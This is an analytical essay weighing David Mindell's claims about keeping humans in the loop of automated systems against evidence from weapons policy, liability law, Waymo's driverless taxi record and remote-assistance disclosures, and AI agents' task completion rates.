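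The Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons also predates the book. It required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) notes that the 2023 version keeps the phrase. According to a Congressional Research Service explanation quoted by the National Academies, the rule requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not real-time control.

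Those questions sound like Mindell's, but a commander could answer them all before launch. The rule therefore fits the weak form of his descriptive claim, in which someone only needs to have set the machine its task. A NATO working group asked for more in 2019, saying that meaningful control requires a person to have freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. This is much closer to the strong form, in which people can step in while the machine is working.

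### Humans in the loop in law

Legal scholars also worry that the person kept in the loop may get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organization for ethnographers, the nearest human operator absorbs the responsibility and so protects the technology's reputation.

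Elish was suspicious of the language of partnership. In an abstract on the University of Miami School of Law's page *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, she describes the prevailing rhetoric that robots work alongside people and that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the automation. She argues that shared control in practice makes it harder to say who is accountable.

This is a problem for Mindell as well as for the teaming researchers. His method is to look for the people in any supposedly autonomous system, and a company's lawyers could use the same method to find someone to blame. Finding those people doesn't show that any of them could have prevented the accident. On the 2017 panel with Mindell, Andrew Lacher of MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, called the human the "senior partner". But Godofsky also quotes him as saying that "the human can't be the safety net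 for the automation", because the machine may hand back control at the hardest moment.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) turn this into advice for regulators. They criticize the "MABA-MABA" approach, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", which divides a task by listing what each does well. Combining a person and a machine creates new problems, such as the handover between them, that these lists don't reveal. Crootof and colleagues want policymakers to decide what role the human should play and to regulate the whole system, instead of "carelessly placing a human in the loop".

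Their advice fits Mindell's argument well, but they say they draw on legal case studies and human-factors engineering, which he drew on too. The legal scholar Meg Leta Jones draws even more explicitly on the older engineering work. She writes that humans will always be in the loop and warns of the "ironies of automation law", a phrase that echoes Bainbridge. She also urges policymakers to change their focus, as system engineers did three decades earlier.

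Recent work on teaming has also developed without reference to Mindell. None of the 177 references in Chen and colleagues' paper is to him, though they say machines must act as "effective teammates rather than mere tools". Wood doesn't cite him either, but proposes a way around the dispute. He would have soldiers and doctors start by treating opaque AI systems somewhat as a handler treats a military dog. The handler is plainly responsible for the dog and knows it well enough to sense when something is off, without being able to explain the dog's reasoning. Wood expects people to progress to treating the systems as collaborators.

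Wood would prepare a soldier for an autonomous machine through long familiarity with it, because he thinks adaptive systems will always be somewhat unpredictable. Mindell's helicopter team instead made the machine predictable enough for a Marine to direct with very little training. The team's approach is safer when a few modes can cover the job, but it helps less with a system whose usefulness depends on adapting to situations its designers did not foresee.

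## Driverless cars, AI agents and the case for full autonomy

The best case for removing the operator starts from evidence that Mindell accepts. People who only monitor a machine cope badly when it suddenly hands control back. Mindell concluded that designers should keep the driver involved, but an engineer could equally conclude that a sufficiently reliable car should never hand control back, because without a driver there is no risk of a failed handover.

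An operator can make a reliable machine worse in other ways. People react more slowly than computers, get tired or drunk, and cost money for every hour on the road. Someone who can overrule a good machine will sometimes do so when the machine is right. The argument requires only a machine that does better alone than with the operators actually available, even if it isn't perfect. On this view, developing driver assistance doesn't complete most of the work of building a driverless car. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless-car project, calls the attempt to evolve driver assistance into a driverless car a "false summit".

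### What happened to Mindell's forecast

In 2015, Mindell predicted that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful model. According to MIT News, he observed that Google's cars would have to identify every nearby object correctly, rely on perfectly updated maps and avoid all software glitches. He also thought people were uncomfortable giving up control of driving to "a big, opaque corporation", and pointed out that other companies were not following Google's approach.

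Eleven years later, Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Some of these services were still admitting riders gradually in September, but by mid-October anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a car, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Two weeks later, the company began adding nearly 250 square miles across five existing markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

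California's regulator publishes the most detailed figures. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 4.08 million driverless rides in the state between July and September, including about 51,000 a day in September. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency count of about 8,000 commercial robotaxis in roughly 20 cities worldwide at the end of 2025.

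Mindell's forecast was mostly wrong. He expected full autonomy in niches such as Disney World and college campuses, but it has spread beyond them to Los Angeles. Enough people have been willing to hand over control, and other companies have adopted Google's goal. Tesla, for example, says it has run a driverless service in Austin since June 2025.

Mindell expected driverless cars to lose in the market within about ten years, but after eleven years their use is expanding. Ordinary cars with driver assistance vastly outnumber robotaxis, but a better defense of his forecast is that nobody yet knows how profitable robotaxis will be. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second.

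The outcome also counts against a historical pattern Mindell described to Robohub in 2017, in which autonomous systems become less autonomous when they enter real human environments. Waymo started with safety drivers in its cars and then removed them. In the same interview, however, Mindell said that the history of technology "does not predict the future".

### The crash record and the word "brittle"

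The best crash comparison comes from Waymo itself and covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's researchers compare the crashes that the company must report to federal regulators, regardless of fault, with police records of crashes involving human-driven passenger vehicles. They adjust the human rate to reflect where Waymo drives most in each city. For injury crashes, they also allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.

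| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row amounts to about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%.

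The company has an interest in the result, but it uses public crash reports and publishes the list so that other researchers can check its work. The benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison can't establish that the cars are safer there. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has already mapped. These limits restrict where the result applies, but they don't plausibly explain such a large gap on city streets.

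A more important limit for Mindell's argument is that the comparison sets Waymo against the average human driver. Mindell recommended an involved driver supported by rich automation, and Waymo's benchmark doesn't separate out such drivers. Human-centered automation might therefore do much better than the benchmark. But to match Waymo it would have to prevent about 19 in 20 serious crashes, and its advocates now need evidence that it can.

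A "brittle" system, to use Mindell's word, works well under expected conditions and fails abruptly outside them, which an average over millions of ordinary miles can hide. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's software can request human confirmation of what the car should do at a dark signal, and so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Waymo acknowledged that the backlog caused delays and congestion, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

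Stopping is usually safer than crashing, but a stopped car can block a fire engine. In a filing, San Francisco city agencies described three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. Waymo told the regulator it knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand.

Both sides can use this episode. A supporter of full autonomy could say that the human check was the bottleneck, and that cars with better software would have crossed the junction without it. Mindell could reply that human drivers would have got through one at a time, while a shared software rule and a shared pool of staff held up many cars at once. That arrangement can fairly be called brittle, and similar trouble may follow as the service spreads. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations their software isn't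 prepared for. So Mindell identified a real weakness but overestimated how much it would hold the design back.

### How much human help the cars use

The people who answer these requests provide remote assistance to vehicles that normally run without an operator on board. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this assistance. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Markey's staff were asking Mindell's question about where the people are and what they do, but they don't cite him.

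The companies were more forthcoming about what their staff can do. For Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, said remote staff can only give information or advice. The other companies' replies to Markey describe a range of powers:

| Company | What remote staff can do |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one that the vehicle proposes |
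| Zoox | Monitor the fleet, assess a scene and suggest a path |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest a path; specially trained staff can also prompt a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but had done so only in training |
| Tesla | Change the car's path, nudge it forward or back and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph |

The line between advising and driving is less clear than the table suggests. Every company assured Senator Edward J. Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information, according to Markey's office. The assistant never touched the controls, but the bad advice led to the illegal maneuver. This is also a case of a person adding error to an automated system, although the car's software should have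 caught the mistake.

These disclosures make it possible to test Mindell's claim that people remain somewhere in the system. In its weak form, the claim is almost impossible to refute, because a car that drove for ten years without requesting human help would satisfy it as easily as the undersea robot Jason. An engineer or a regulator therefore can't use it to tell how the two machines differ.

Three measurable questions would be more useful: how many staff there are per vehicle, how often they intervene per mile, and whether they can drive or only advise. Someone who thinks a machine is autonomous could then set a threshold in advance and check whether the machine meets it.

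In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles. The number of vehicles operating per agent is lower, because some of the fleet is always parked, charging or under repair.

The weekly mileage gives a better estimate. Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week. Assuming an average speed of 20 miles per hour, they spent 200,000 hours a week on the move. Dividing by the 168 hours in a week gives about 1,200 cars moving at any moment, or 17 for each agent. Staff time comes to about 1.8 minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests, whereas an ordinary taxi needs a driver for the whole trip.

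The California data partly fill the gap that the companies left on interventions per mile. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops in the third quarter at which Waymo's remote staff helped a car. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in that period, so staff helped about once every 206 miles, or about 4 times for every 100 rides.

The count of assisted stops is an imperfect measure of how much the cars depend on human help. The regulator, CPUC, describes a stoppage event as one in which a vehicle is not moving when it should be, so the count may miss help given to a moving car. It may also include unnecessary help, since Waymo argues that nobody can be certain in every case that the car needed it. Waymo told Markey that software improvements had materially reduced requests per mile over time. The California rate of assisted stops was flat between the second and third quarters of 2026, but two quarters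 are too few to establish a trend.

By this test, the strong form of Mindell's claim, that people step in while the machine is working, is true of Waymo. But a person typically spends only seconds on a request, and the car avoids collisions by itself. Interiano explains that an Aurora truck is supposed to pull over safely if nobody answers, and Waymo says its cars can do the same. These vehicles therefore do not need people from second to second to avoid crashing, but the San Francisco outage suggests that people are still needed to keep a service running.

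The figures are less useful for judging whether the machines have replaced human work. Waymo told Markey that its remote agents are a small part of a workforce that includes mechanics, electricians, cleaners and security guards. Salvador describes the work as redistributed across different roles. Both accounts fit Mindell's point that machines don't replace people one for one. But without the total hours of work per ride, nobody outside the company can tell whether a driverless taxi uses more labor than an ordinary one or much less.

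### What the SAE levels leave out

The usual vocabulary for automated cars captures very little of this. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation:

- **Level 0:** a person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- **Level 1:** the car controls either steering or speed.
- **Level 2:** the car controls both, while the driver supervises.
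- **Level 3:** the car drives itself under certain conditions, but a person must take over on request.
- **Level 4:** the car drives itself and can reach a safe stop without a person, but only under certain conditions, such as within a mapped area.
- **Level 5:** the car can do this wherever a person could drive.

A robotaxi without a safety driver is generally a level 4 vehicle. The level doesn't depend on how many cars each remote assistant covers, or on how much mapping and maintenance the service requires. This is a fair criticism of how people use the levels, but SAE designed them to specify who is responsible for driving, which regulators also need to know. Its standard distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving and discourages the word "autonomous", partly because the word obscures a vehicle's dependence on outside help.

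In *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe made the broader criticism that the levels encourage people to see full automation as the natural destination and draw attention away from the people and infrastructure that make a vehicle work. This closely resembles Mindell's attack on the myth of linear progress, but Stayton was working with Mindell at the time, so the paper is poor evidence that the argument had spread beyond Mindell's circle.

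Chris Tennant and Stilgoe reached a similar conclusion from different evidence in *The Attachments of "Autonomous" Vehicles* (2021). They drew on 50 interviews with developers, researchers and others involved with the technology, and used "attachments" to mean everything a vehicle depends on, from software to road markings and the behavior of other road users. Some interviewees expected more data to overcome these dependencies. Others planned to "solve the world one place at a time", or to simplify the places where the cars would drive. Waymo's expansion looks most like the one-place-at-a-time approach. The result is very close to what Mindell calls situated autonomy, except that no driver sits in the car.

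Mindell also took his argument into policy. He co-chaired the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future with the economist David Autor, and wrote its 2020 brief *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy* with Stayton and the roboticist John Leonard. The brief continues his earlier work, so it shouldn't count as evidence that others took up his argument.

The brief's forecast was more cautious than the one in Mindell's book. It predicted that cars without safety drivers would take at least a decade to spread over large areas and would arrive region by region. The regional pattern has proved correct, but the timing is not yet settled. The brief is also easier to reconcile with Waymo's success, because it mainly predicted a slow arrival, whereas the book predicted that another design would do better.

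### AI agents

AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can be measured by the share of tasks they complete unaided, much as driverless cars are measured by interventions per mile. For example, a hypothetical company's agents might finish a quarter of their tasks without help in the spring and half by the autumn.

The agents would still need people to do the other half of the tasks, and someone would have chosen the tasks. But a completion rate that doubled so quickly would be a weak basis for saying that people will always have to step in. Mindell's forecast about cars was wrong because it treated the limits of existing machines as a guide to which design would win. A completion rate also doesn't measure how much time people spend choosing tasks and checking the results, which Mindell would want to know. An agent that finishes twice as many tasks could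 give its users more to check, or it could need less of their attention per task.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that human and organizational change, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Mindell's undersea engineers ran into a similar problem when they tried to automate the search for vents, which was hard to define. But the resemblance doesn't establish that Mindell influenced the paper, and its claim is mainly about speed. Organizations could take decades to reorganize around AI agents and still end up with systems that rarely need a person to step in, so Mindell could be wrong about where the technology is heading even if Kapoor and his colleagues are right.
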